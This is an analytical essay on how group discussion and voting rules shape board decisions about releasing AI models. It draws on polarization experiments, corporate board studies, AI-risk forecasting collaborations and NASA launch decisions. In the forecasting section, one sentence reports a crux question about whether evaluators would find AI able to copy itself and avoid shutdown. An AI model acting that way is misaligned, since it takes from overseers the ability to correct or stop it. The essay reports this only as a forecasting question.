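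In these experiments, "polarization" means that the whole group moves the same way, whereas in politics it usually means that two camps move apart. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes the group's median position before discussion as the best predictor of the direction. It applies this to experiments in which American groups became bolder and Taiwanese groups more cautious. The Americans had started out inclined toward risk and the Taiwanese against it, so discussion could have worked the same way in both countries.

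If the same held for the five directors in the example, discussion could push the same group toward release or toward holding, depending on the risk estimate. Before anyone speaks, four of the five favor release at an estimate of 0.15%, and four favor holding at 1.5%. Discussion would strengthen the board's initial leaning in either case, making it overreact to the safety team's estimate.

However, the questionnaire deals with much larger risks than a board would consider. Subjects had to accept at least a 1 in 10 chance of failure or refuse outright. Even the boldest of the five directors tolerates less than a 2% chance of catastrophe, so all five would have had to refuse. The experiments show that discussion can move people between a 50% and a 70% chance of success, but applying that result to a choice between a 0.2% and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe is a long extrapolation.

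### Why discussion might change people's minds

Bem and colleagues attributed the risky shift to diffusion of responsibility. Members of a group share the blame if a gamble goes wrong, so each may feel freer to take it. The researchers found support for this explanation by varying the conditions of their experiments with money. But shared blame should make groups bolder about every decision, so it doesn't explain why they become more cautious about marriage or why discussion shifted French students' opinions of de Gaulle.

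Diffusion of responsibility may still add to the shift in some settings. In *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, a Michigan State University thesis, Runyan asked groups to agree on a gamble for someone outside the group. Groups that only gave advice chose riskier gambles than groups whose decisions were binding, and groups of friends chose riskier gambles than groups of strangers. Whether the outside person was real or hypothetical made no difference.

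OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also advises without deciding. Runyan's result suggests that such a group might recommend more risk than it would accept if its own decision were final. But the result is a weak basis for a prediction, because people whose job is to look for dangers probably feel more responsible for them than students feel for someone else's bet.

Another explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as at least as bold as their peers, or at least as careful if their peers admire caution. In a discussion, some learn that the others are bolder or more careful than they had assumed, and they move the same way. If this is right, hearing what the others chose should be enough to cause a shift, even if nobody gives a reason.

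According to the theory of persuasive arguments, people instead shift their positions because they hear reasons they hadn't thought of. Suppose each of the five directors knows a different reason to release a model, and all of them know the same single reason to hold it. Each starts with one reason on each side, but after an open discussion, each has heard five reasons to release and one to hold. Even if everyone responds sensibly to the arguments, the board could end up more confident about releasing than any member was before, because the members happened to bring more arguments for release. If the theory is right, seeing the others' votes without their reasons should have little effect.

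In *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking*, Wallach and Kogan (1964) separated the effects of learning what peers had chosen, discussing the choice, and having to agree. Groups that discussed the choice shifted toward risk whether or not they had to agree, while groups that had to agree without discussion did not become riskier. This counts against the idea that knowing others' choices is enough to cause the shift, though discussion can reveal how strongly people hold their views as well as their reasons.

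The debate continued into the late 1970s. Sanders and Baron maintained that the wish to compare well with others drives the shift, and that arguments make it easier. The reply, *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, insisted that arguments alone were enough to explain it. In a 1986 meta-analysis, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute and that persuasive arguments usually have the larger effect. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*, which summarizes 11 experiments conducted mostly in West Germany, also draws on both theories. Those experiments covered estimates of probability as well as willingness to take risks, so discussion could in principle affect both in a release decision.

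Both theories give little weight to the effect of repeating one's own views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. People who stated their views repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments and worked them into their own. An executive who has presented the case for a launch at six meetings may therefore believe it more firmly by the sixth, even without new evidence.

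According to a later theory, people who identify with a group move toward the view they consider typical of it. If they are contrasting themselves with a rival, they may exaggerate what sets them apart, so the view they consider typical is more extreme than the group's real average. The leaders of an AI company could become bolder by thinking about an overcautious competitor, or more careful by thinking about a reckless one, without learning anything about their own model.

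### Groups that start out divided

Most of these experiments used groups whose members already leaned the same way. When a board is split into two camps of similar size, the comparison and argument explanations predict opposite results. The camps should move apart if people compare themselves mainly with their own side, but come closer together if people respond to arguments, because each camp hears reasons it hadn't considered.

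*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments that tested this with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved much closer together. The groups as a whole also shifted somewhat toward the side they had favored at the start, which is the usual polarization, but this shift was small compared with the convergence between the camps.

At the original risk estimate of 0.3%, the five directors are almost evenly split, with three wanting to release and two wanting to hold. If they respond to discussion as the undergraduates did, the bolder and the more cautious directors should mostly move closer together in their risk tolerance. The group may also shift slightly toward release.

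That would require each side to have something new to tell the other. The five directors already agree on the facts and values, so an argument about how the model might fail would change nothing. They could only argue about how cautious a person should be, and people may have fewer arguments about that or find them less persuasive.

### Groups with real money

Economists who studied the subject in the 2000s used simpler tasks than the stories and paid people according to their choices. A typical task is a list of paired lotteries. In each pair, the safer lottery has two prizes close in value, and the riskier one has a large prize and a small one. The chance of winning the better prize rises down the list. Most people start with the safer lottery and then switch to the riskier one, and the later they switch, the more risk-averse they are.

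Baker, Laury and Williams (2008) used this task in *Comparing Small-Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery-Choice Experiments* and found no significant difference between the average switching points of three-person groups and separate individuals. However, the difference between groups and individuals varied with the chance of winning. In another version, the same people chose alone, then in a group, then alone again. The groups chose the safer lottery more often than their members had on average, and the group decision affected what the members chose afterward.

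*Risk preference differentials of small groups and individuals* (Shupp and Williams, 2008) compared how much individuals and groups of three would pay for a lottery. Groups were more risk-averse than individuals when the chance of winning was low and less risk-averse when it was high. Groups also differed less from one another than individuals did. In a 2009 experiment by David Masclet and colleagues, groups voted repeatedly until they were unanimous, and they too were more cautious than individuals when the chance of winning was low. Bolder members were more likely than cautious ones to change their votes to fit in.

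These findings support neither a general risky shift nor a general cautious one. They conflict partly because the experiments make different comparisons. An experiment that compares groups with other people can find no difference even when the groups' choices depart from the average of their own members' choices. The chance of winning also matters. Shupp and Williams found groups bolder than individuals on lotteries with a high chance of winning, which might worry a board because a release with a 99.7% chance of going well resembles those lotteries. But the worst result in such a lottery is usually to win little or nothing, while the worst result of a release could be a hundred times as bad as success is good, and researchers can't offer that gamble in a laboratory.

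### Whose preferences win

A group's choice doesn't have to match the average of its members' preferences. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, let groups deliberate freely and then looked at which members' earlier choices best predicted the group's choice. The groups chose between lotteries and played a game about returning gifts. In both, the median member had a significant influence. Members near the median also had influence, generally more than those further from it.

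To test whether moderate people are simply more persuasive, Ambrus and colleagues placed the same people in different groups, where their preferences could be near the middle of one group and at the edge of another. A person's position in the group seemed to affect their influence.

In the example board of five, this would give a large say to the director with k = 2 and a tolerance of 0.50%, followed by the directors with k = 1 and k = 5. Making the most cautious director twice as cautious would not change the median tolerance, but replacing the boldest director with someone as cautious as the most cautious one would lower it to 0.20%. So a strict newcomer such as Christiano may have more effect by shifting a committee's median than by arguing for an extreme position.

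The median also casts some doubt on the classic experiments. In the earlier example, six people answered 3, 5, 5, 5, 7 and 9, so their median is 5 and their average is 5.7. If the group adopts 5, Stoner's method counts a shift toward risk, even though three of the six chose 5 from the start and nobody needed to be persuaded. A few members with unusually cautious or unusually bold views pull the average away from the median, so a group that follows its median will seem to have shifted.

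The five directors show the same effect in the other direction. Their average tolerance is about 0.75%, because the boldest director pulls it up, but a majority vote would settle on the median, 0.50%. A psychologist who compared the vote with the average would report a shift of a third toward caution, although no director had changed her mind.

This can't explain all of the risky shift, since the subjects who faced pain and lost money still took more risk when they decided in private afterward. But it does mean the gap between a group's answer and its members' average answer is a poor measure of how discussion affected them.

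In *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) separated the effect of communication from the effect of aggregating votes. Their subjects chose alone, then in groups of three under either majority rule or unanimity, then alone again. Any change between the two rounds of individual choices was an effect of communication. The researchers also used the first round to work out what each group would have decided if its members had voted without talking. The difference between this simulated decision and the real one was a second measure of communication, while any effect of the vote count alone was an effect of aggregation.

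The subjects did two kinds of task. In the first, one lottery was at least as good as the other in every respect, so there was a demonstrably correct answer, though the presentation made it hard to see. Groups made fewer mistakes on these tasks than individuals did, and both talking and voting helped. Someone who had spotted the answer could explain it to the others.

The other tasks were versions of the Allais puzzle, in which many people's choices don't fit expected utility and there is no agreed right answer. Talking had almost no effect on these tasks, but counting votes did have an effect. In one version, it made groups depart from expected utility more often than individuals did.

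For example, suppose a group of three decides by majority vote between a safer and a riskier lottery in each of two related pairs. Ana picks the safer lottery in both pairs, and Ben picks the riskier one in both. Each is consistent with expected utility. Cal picks the safer lottery in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, which is the Allais pattern. Ana and Cal outvote Ben in the first pair, so the group picks the safer lottery. Ben and Cal outvote Ana in the second, so it picks the riskier one. The group therefore has the Allais pattern, though two of its three members don't.

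Baillon and colleagues' results suggest that discussion is most useful when someone can show that an answer is wrong. A safety team that has miscalculated the chance of a failure can learn this from a colleague. A director with k = 5 has made no such mistake, so on this evidence discussion might not change her position. But the Allais tasks test whether choices are consistent, not how much risk people accept overall. Subjects could have become bolder or more cautious without becoming more or less consistent, so the experiment doesn't overturn the older finding that discussion can shift private choices.

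### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In the lottery experiments, strangers have about an hour to agree on something they have little reason to care about. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, had people argue for eight weeks about whether AI will destroy humanity. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this method adversarial collaboration, which means that people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

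There were 22 participants. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants included AI safety researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Everyone estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery for at least a million years.

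The organizers tried to make sure the two groups understood each other. The skeptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Participants debated in an online forum, where moderators stepped in if the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the organizers asked both to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

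The estimates hardly moved.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the start, the concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the skeptics', and at the end it was still about 167 times as high. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs.

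This group was evenly divided, with 11 people on each side, like the undergraduate groups that had converged strongly. The results likely differed because the students were discussing an unfamiliar question and could hear a good argument for the first time, while many of these participants had thought about AI risk for years. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between them.

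The organizers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers should change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet answering even this question could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. The skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in practice and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. They tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from cases where the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had led to the extinction of others.

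Another informative question for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer a more rational explanation for this than social comparison. If people whose judgment you trust have become more worried, they have probably learned something.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same outcome from an earlier and larger tournament. Specialists and superforecasters had four months to discuss threats to humanity and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

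Experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates when asked about a much smaller harm than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. The survey used a different panel from the collaboration, so it doesn't show that anyone has been persuaded since 2023. It does suggest that directors from these two camps might find it easier to agree about a serious accident than about extinction.

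All of these projects measured participants' risk estimates and never asked them to decide what risk to accept, though a few of their comments touch on tolerance. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another participant thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. Two directors who held that view could still disagree about the probability after eight weeks of discussion and vote the same way.

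## Do real boards and launch committees shift in the same way?

The psychologists could measure a shift because they asked people for their views before and after a discussion. Directors rarely give researchers their views at either point. Suppose the five directors in the example vote four to one for release at a risk estimate of 0.3%. An outsider who sees that result can't tell that discussion changed someone's vote, because the outsider doesn't know that the directors favored release by three to two beforehand. Most boards don't publish their votes, so researchers have to work out the directors' starting views from other evidence.

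### Experience on other boards

In *Group polarization on corporate boards* (2013), the management scholar David Zhu studied acquisition premiums, the amount a company pays above the market price to buy another company. Many directors of large American companies also sit on other boards, whose major decisions are on record. A director who has seen high premiums elsewhere will probably think a high premium is normal, so Zhu used the average premium in the directors' past experience to estimate their average view before the meeting.

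The test for polarization is whether the new decision is more extreme than that average. In simplified form:

new decision = typical decision + slope × (directors' average experience − typical decision)

A slope of 1 means the board approves the premium its members' experience would suggest. A slope below 1 means it moderates their leaning, and a slope above 1 means it exaggerates that leaning. For example, if the typical premium is 35% and the slope is 1.27, directors used to premiums of 50% would approve about 54%, while directors used to 20% would approve about 16%.

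Zhu found this pattern in both directions, whereas a general taste for expensive deals would explain only the high premiums. In *Group Polarization in Board Decisions About CEO Compensation*, Zhu (2014) found the same pattern in CEO pay at Fortune 500 companies from 1995 to 2006. Outside directors, who don't work for the company, approved even higher pay if they had seen high pay on other boards, and even lower pay if they had seen low pay. Zhu's dissertation, *Group Polarization on Corporate Boards*, used records from 1991 to 2006 and also covered decisions to diversify into new lines of business.

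Boards polarized less when the directors in the minority had more expertise in the kind of decision at hand, or more power relative to the majority. They also polarized less when directors were demographically similar, perhaps because people listen more readily to a dissenter who resembles them. Boards with more influence over management polarized more. The 2014 article also reports less polarization when the minority's experience came from a similar setting, but this is less certain because the dissertation found no significant effect for a closely related measure.

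Expertise is the most relevant of these to AI. Paul Christiano, the critic on OpenAI's safety committee, has evaluated frontier models himself. If Zhu's result applies here, Christiano could restrain the other members more than an equally worried director with no technical background could, even if he never wins a vote.

### Chinese companies in decline

*Group Polarization in Board Decisions about Strategic Change* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) applied the same test to companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2008 to 2018. It covered only years when a company's return on assets fell below what its own past would predict, which left 8,172 observations from 2,537 companies. It measured strategic change by shifts in six financial ratios, including research spending, inventories and debt, after adjusting for industry-wide changes.

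The slope was 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 1.40. The effect disappeared on boards where women held at least 22% of the seats, as they did in about a quarter of the sample. Zhang and colleagues suggest that female directors encourage open debate, so boards give minority opinions more consideration.

Errors in estimating directors' views normally flatten the slope, so they are unlikely to produce one above 1. But a slope above 1 can arise without any board discussion, because Zhang and colleagues included the company's own past in its directors' experience. Suppose a company usually changes by 2 units more than average in a bad year. If half of its directors' experience comes from that company and half from others where the figure is 0, their average experience is 1. When the company changes by its usual 2 units, it looks as if the board doubled its members' leaning. The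 researchers controlled for size, age, ownership and profitability, but not for how much each company usually changes.

The financial ratios are also an imperfect record of what a board decided. When sales fall, inventories rise as a share of sales even if the directors do nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe any discussions and that their model leaves 87% of the variation in strategic change unexplained. Their result somewhat supports polarization outside the United States, but less strongly than the narrow confidence interval suggests.

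It also conflicts with Zhu's work on board power. In China, boards that were stronger relative to the chief executive polarized less. Zhang and colleagues reason that directors speak more freely when they don't fear the chief executive. But a strong board may also act on its own leanings, including exaggerated ones, which would fit Zhu's results. Both effects could be real, so we can't tell from these studies whether giving an AI company's board more power over its executives would make its release decisions more extreme.

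Boards can also fail to act on worries that most of their members share. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by James Westphal and Michael Bednar on struggling companies. Directors underestimated how worried their colleagues were, so they kept quiet about their own concerns, and their boards were less likely to change strategy. At an AI company, the same misunderstanding could allow a release that most directors privately doubted.

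### Evidence that groups moderate

Other field studies suggest that groups avoid extremes. In *Board size and the variability of corporate performance*, Cheng (2008) found that companies with larger boards had steadier stock returns and profits. They also spent less on research and made fewer acquisitions. Cheng attributes this to the additional compromises a larger board needs to reach agreement. *Board structure, firm performance variability and national culture* also reports steadier performance under larger boards in an international sample, and the effect was stronger in more individualistic countries.

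Companies with large boards differ from those with small ones in many other ways, so a betting contest in Alaska is a useful check. Every year people pay to guess when the ice on the Tanana River will break up, and the closest guess wins the jackpot, which was $304,000 in 2002. Some people bet alone and others form pools. In *Moderation in Groups*, Adams and Ferreira (2010) compared 290,051 guesses from that year. Individuals' guesses varied more than those of pools, with a standard deviation of 6.84 days compared with 5.94. About 1.6% of individual guesses were earlier than any break-up on record, compared with 0.9% of pool guesses.

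People who make extreme guesses might avoid joining pools, so Adams and Ferreira looked at people who bet both alone and in pools. They found that the same person was more likely to make an extreme guess when betting alone, which means that pools didn't just attract moderate people. This doesn't prove that pool members talked one another out of extreme guesses, because a member who failed to persuade the others could still buy a separate ticket. A director who loses a vote on releasing a model doesn't have a similar option.

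Professionals with more at stake show similar results. In *Is a Team Different from the Sum of its Parts?*, Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi studied American stock funds from 1994 to 2003, using 12,339 yearly observations. Teams stayed closer to the usual investment styles than solo managers did and concentrated less on particular industries. Solo managers ran about 75% of the funds in the top 1% of returns and 74% of those in the bottom 1%, but only 66% of those in the middle. Larger teams were more moderate than smaller ones.

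Bär and colleagues conclude that extreme opinions average out, and reject the theory that groups shift toward extremes. Barahona, Cassella and Jansen (2022) point out that such comparisons are difficult because managers who work in teams may be different kinds of people from those who work alone. Bär and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as age and education, but those may not capture a taste for risk.

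Varied membership may moderate a board too, although the evidence is mixed. *Board diversity, firm risk, and corporate policies* (Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker, 2018) used an index that combined several kinds of diversity. It found that companies with more diverse boards had less volatile returns, mainly because they had safer financial policies, yet they invested more in research and development. An earlier version of the paper also found more friction on diverse boards. Gender diversity alone may not have this effect. According to the CFA Institute (2016), *Women on board* (Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff, 2016) found that women on boards had no effect on risk once the researchers accounted for riskier companies appointing fewer women.

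A company can have a steady share price and still run a small risk of disaster. If the disaster hasn't happened, or would mostly hurt people who own no shares, the risk may hardly affect the company's returns. The diverse boards that Bernile and colleagues studied borrowed cautiously while funding more research. An AI company that did the same could have a dangerous model even though its finances were sound.

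### How averaging and polarization can both occur

As with the lottery experiments, the answer depends partly on what the board is compared with. A board can be more extreme than its members' average opinion, which Zhu tested, and still less extreme than a typical person deciding alone, which the moderation studies tested.

Suppose five-member boards draw their members from a population whose opinions have a standard deviation of 1. If members' opinions are unrelated, the boards' average opinions have a standard deviation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, because bold and cautious members offset one another. If discussion then moves each board's average to 1.27 times its original distance from the typical opinion, as in Zhang and colleagues' estimate, the standard deviation rises to 0.57, still well below 1. A researcher who compared these boards with individuals would therefore find moderation,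 even though discussion had polarized the boards.

Members of a real board usually have some opinions in common. If c is the correlation between any two members' opinions, the standard deviation of the boards' averages is √((1 + 4c)/5).

| Correlation between members' opinions | Spread of boards' averages | Spread after discussion multiplies it by 1.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
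| 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

At a correlation above about 0.53, the boards are more extreme than individuals, because members disagree too little for averaging to outweigh polarization. Fund managers and people betting on ice may disagree enough for averaging to have the larger effect, but a board may not if its members come from the same few companies or its chief executive helped to choose them.

*Board Groupthink* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) offers related evidence from large and mid-sized American companies between 1996 and 2010. Groupthink occurs when a group's desire to agree crowds out criticism, and the paper uses the time directors had served together as a sign of it. Longer shared service had no effect on companies' value on average, but it went with lower value in fast-changing industries, mainly at companies with smaller boards. Frontier AI companies fit that description. However,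 long shared service is a rough sign of groupthink, and Coles and colleagues accept that something else could explain the result.

### The shuttle launch of July 2006

None of these researchers could watch a group argue over a possible catastrophe, but NASA's records of a 2006 space shuttle flight, STS-121, come closer to showing such an argument. In 2003, foam from the external fuel tank damaged the shuttle Columbia during launch, and all seven astronauts died when it broke apart on its return. Another shuttle, Discovery, lost a 1-pound piece of foam in July 2005. Engineers then removed the ramp it had come from, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Smaller pieces of foam called ice-frost ramps still covered brackets on the tank and could also break off.

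Engineers believed that debris from these ramps would weigh no more than 0.2 pounds, but they couldn't prove it. NASA considered changing the ramps before the flight. But Spaceflight Now reported that in a wind tunnel test, the new design lost a large chunk while the old one shed only a little. Managers decided to fly the old design and keep working on a better one.

At the flight readiness review in June 2006, the ramps had a formal rating of "probable/catastrophic", for the likelihood and severity of a failure. That put them in the "unacceptable risk" category, and no shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category. After two days of discussion, most of those present voted to fly. Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted "no-go". A group of propulsion engineers also objected, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch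 was widespread* (2006). They thought a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program" and called the risk unacceptable. The NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch.

Griffin and the two officials agreed about the danger to the astronauts. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, Griffin argues that a debris strike would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the crew could try a repair or wait on the International Space Station for another shuttle. Scolese also relied on the station as a refuge, though he called it an "undesirable situation". In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), O'Connor and Scolese wrote that they believed the crew could return safely. They wanted a redesign before launch because they feared losing the orbiter.

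Griffin disagreed that the threat was "probable/catastrophic", according to *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006). He also gave a lot of weight to avoiding delay, because the government planned to retire the shuttles in 2010 and NASA needed them to finish the space station. He told reporters that NASA would have to accept some "programmatic risk", meaning risk to its plans and equipment, to finish in time.

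People may have disagreed partly because they were thinking about different periods. If each flight had a 3% chance of disaster, to take an invented figure, the chance of at least one over 15 flights would be about 37%. An engineer thinking about the rest of the program could call a disaster probable, while an administrator deciding on a single launch could reasonably say it wasn't.

### What the recorded dissent achieved

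O'Connor and Scolese didn't appeal, mainly because they thought the crew would be safe, but also because there was nobody left to persuade inside the agency. O'Connor told reporters that he had voted no-go partly to make sure Griffin himself would make the decision. In the statement in *NASA’s Chief Engineer, Safety Officer Weigh in on STS-121 Launch Decision*, he and Scolese accepted that Griffin and the review board had made an "informed decision". They could therefore recommend against launching and still cooperate.

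The dissent put the choice before the person with the most authority and led him to defend it in public, though it did not delay the launch. The objectors could also say exactly what they objected to. According to the Los Angeles Times, Scolese was satisfied with the debate and thought it showed how far NASA had come, because people had once worried that staff couldn't speak openly.

Discovery launched on July 4 and the crew returned safely. This doesn't prove that Griffin was right, because even with a 10% chance of losing the orbiter, nine flights in ten would have returned safely.

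The decision to launch the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 went differently. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. The company at first recommended waiting. NASA managers challenged that advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch, without polling the engineers who still objected. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the objections. A seal failed the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

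Pressure from an important customer and the decision to leave the engineers out of the final poll explain Thiokol's reversal better than group polarization does. Thiokol's engineers and managers began by opposing the launch, so polarization should have made them more cautious. The people in charge in 1986 received a recommendation that no longer included the disagreement, whereas Griffin knew in 2006 who disagreed with him and why.

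### Applying this to AI releases

No one has a comparable dataset of AI boards' votes, and Zhu's method would be hard to use even if the votes were public. It requires many boards with members in common and a long series of similar decisions. Only a few companies build frontier models, executives make most of the release decisions, and each new model has different capabilities. A board can raise or lower an acquisition premium slightly, but it can only vote to release a model or hold it, so polarization would change the result only if it pushed enough directors past their own risk tolerance.

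The lesson from Challenger is easier to apply to AI companies because it depends on who receives which information. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group decides the group's recommendation when members disagree. A chief executive who read only the recommendation might not learn that half the advisers had objected, though OpenAI may also pass on the objections.

O'Connor and Scolese accepted Griffin's decision to launch over their objections because the astronauts had somewhere safe to wait if the launch went wrong. An AI company has a partial equivalent if it can withdraw a model after the first signs of trouble, but not once people have downloaded the weights, or if the harm happens before anyone notices. A safety adviser who expects harm that withdrawing the model wouldn't prevent has less reason to record an objection and then accept the decision.

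The propulsion engineers' concern about the whole program also applies to a company that releases model after model. If each release carries a separate 0.3% chance of catastrophe, ten releases carry about a 3% chance in total. The five directors could approve each one by three votes to two without ever voting on whether to accept the 3% risk.

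## How much does the voting rule change the outcome?

If the board needed four votes for a release instead of three, it would hold all ten of those models.

The board also splits three to two at a risk estimate of 0.4%, which the directors with k = 0.5, 1 and 2 accept and those with k = 5 and 10 do not. It would release the model under majority rule but hold it if the vote had to be unanimous. If one person decides, as the chief executive or a deputy does at OpenAI, the outcome depends on that person's risk tolerance. An executive with k = 2 would release the model, while one with k = 5 would hold it.

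### Quota rules and the decisive director

Majority rule and unanimity are both quota rules, under which a proposal passes if at least a fixed number of members vote for it. The five directors differ only in their risk tolerance, so if one of them accepts a risk, every bolder director does too. A release that needs three votes therefore passes exactly when the third-boldest director accepts the risk, which means the board has the same tolerance as that director.

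| Votes needed to release | Director whose tolerance the board has | Board's tolerance | Result at p = 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k = 0.5 | about 1.97% | release |
| 2 | k = 1 | about 0.99% | release |
| 3 (majority) | k = 2 | about 0.50% | release |
| 4 | k = 5 | about 0.20% | hold |
| 5 (unanimity) | k = 10 | about 0.10% | hold |

Under majority rule, the median director decides the outcome. Raising the number of votes required for release from three to four cuts the board's risk tolerance by about 60%, as much as forbidding the directors to count profit did.

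The outcome also depends on whether the votes are needed to release a model or to halt it, as it does when OpenAI's safety committee ties. Suppose the company releases a model unless four of the five directors vote to halt it. Any two directors can then get the model released by refusing to vote for a halt, so the board's tolerance is 0.99%. This rule makes the board more willing to release a model than majority rule would, even though a company could call it a supermajority safeguard.

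Boards may also have a middle option, such as the restricted release of Mythos Preview. Suppose the options run from holding to restricting to full release, and each director likes an option less the further it is from her favorite. The median director's favorite then beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948.

The result can fail if someone likes the compromise least. Suppose Nora prefers full release, then restriction, then holding. Omar prefers restriction, then holding, then full release. Pia thinks a restricted model would leak anyway and earn nothing, so she prefers holding, then full release, then restriction. Full release beats restriction, restriction beats holding, and holding beats full release, each by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

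### Averaging the directors' tolerances

A board might instead ask each director to state her tolerance, and then combine the five numbers into a single limit. At a risk estimate of 0.6%, the result depends on how the board combines them. The mean of about 0.75% allows the release. The median of 0.50% doesn't, and neither does the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five tolerances multiplied together), which is about 0.45%. The release would lose a direct vote by three to two, so using the mean would allow a release that most of the directors oppose.

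The boldest director can raise the mean much more than the most cautious can lower it, because tolerances can't go below zero but can rise well above their current levels. If the most cautious director accepted no risk, the mean would fall only from 0.75% to 0.73%, whereas if the boldest doubled his tolerance, it would rise to 1.15%. The geometric mean avoids this imbalance by giving doubling and halving equal weight, but a single tolerance of 0 makes the whole board's tolerance 0.

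The mean also depends on what the directors average. If they averaged their values of k, they would get 3.7, which corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.27%. They would then hold back a model with a 0.4% risk, which they would release if they averaged their tolerances instead. The median director is the same person whether the directors are ranked by k or by tolerance.

Averaging also gives directors a reason to misstate their views. At a risk of 1.2%, only the boldest director wants to release. If everyone is honest, the board holds the model, but he can get it released over the other four directors' objections by writing 4.3% instead of his true limit of 1.97%. The others can lower their own numbers to 0, and he can respond by writing a larger one.

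The economists Régis Renault and Alain Trannoy worked out how this kind of contest ends, as Puppe and Rollmann (2021) explain in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. People who want a result above the final average write the highest number allowed, and people who want a lower result write the lowest. At most one person writes something in between, and she gets exactly the result she wants. Suppose each director wants the board's tolerance to be as close as possible to her own and can write anything from 0 to 100%. The boldest would write about 9.9% and the others 0, so the average would be 1.97%, the boldest director's own tolerance. If the highest permitted answer were 2%, the two boldest directors would both write 2% and the board's tolerance would be 0.8%.

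If the board uses the median, a director can't gain by lying. If her true number is above the median, writing a higher one doesn't change the result, and writing one below the median can only move the result further from what she wants. But the median doesn't guarantee honesty. If all five write 1% because they think the chief executive wants that figure, no director can change the result alone, so none has much reason to be the first to write something else.

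Puppe and Rollmann compared the mean and the median in an experiment where groups of five divided a fixed budget among three projects. Each person was assigned an ideal division and proposed an amount for each project. The group then used either the mean proposal for each project or the median, scaled to fit the budget. Under the mean, people mostly proposed extremes when they could easily see that this would help them. Under the median, more people proposed their true ideal, though many still didn't, including people whose answers made no difference to the result. The median also gave results closer to what the members wanted overall. People can more easily see how to exaggerate a single number than a three-part budget, so a board that averaged its members' risk tolerances would probably have at least as much trouble with exaggeration.

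### One approval or two

Even reviewers with the same values may misjudge whether a model is dangerous, and the voting rule affects which mistakes change the final decision.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organizations in which one approval is enough to start a project with organizations in which every reviewer must approve. It calls the first kind polyarchies and the second kind hierarchies. Several companies that can each release a similar model would be a polyarchy.

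Suppose two reviewers decide independently, and each approves a bad model 10% of the time and a good one 90% of the time. If a is the chance that one reviewer approves, the chance that both approve is a², and the chance that at least one approves is 1 − (1 − a)².

| Rule | Bad models released | Good models released |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 19% | 99% |
| Both reviewers must approve | 1% | 81% |

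The rules differ only when one reviewer approves and the other objects. With these error rates, 18% of bad models and 18% of good ones get such a mixed review, so it doesn't help the company tell them apart. If a bad model would cause the −10,000 catastrophe and a good one is worth +100, a company that maximizes expected utility should release models with mixed reviews only if fewer than about 1% of the models it reviews are bad.

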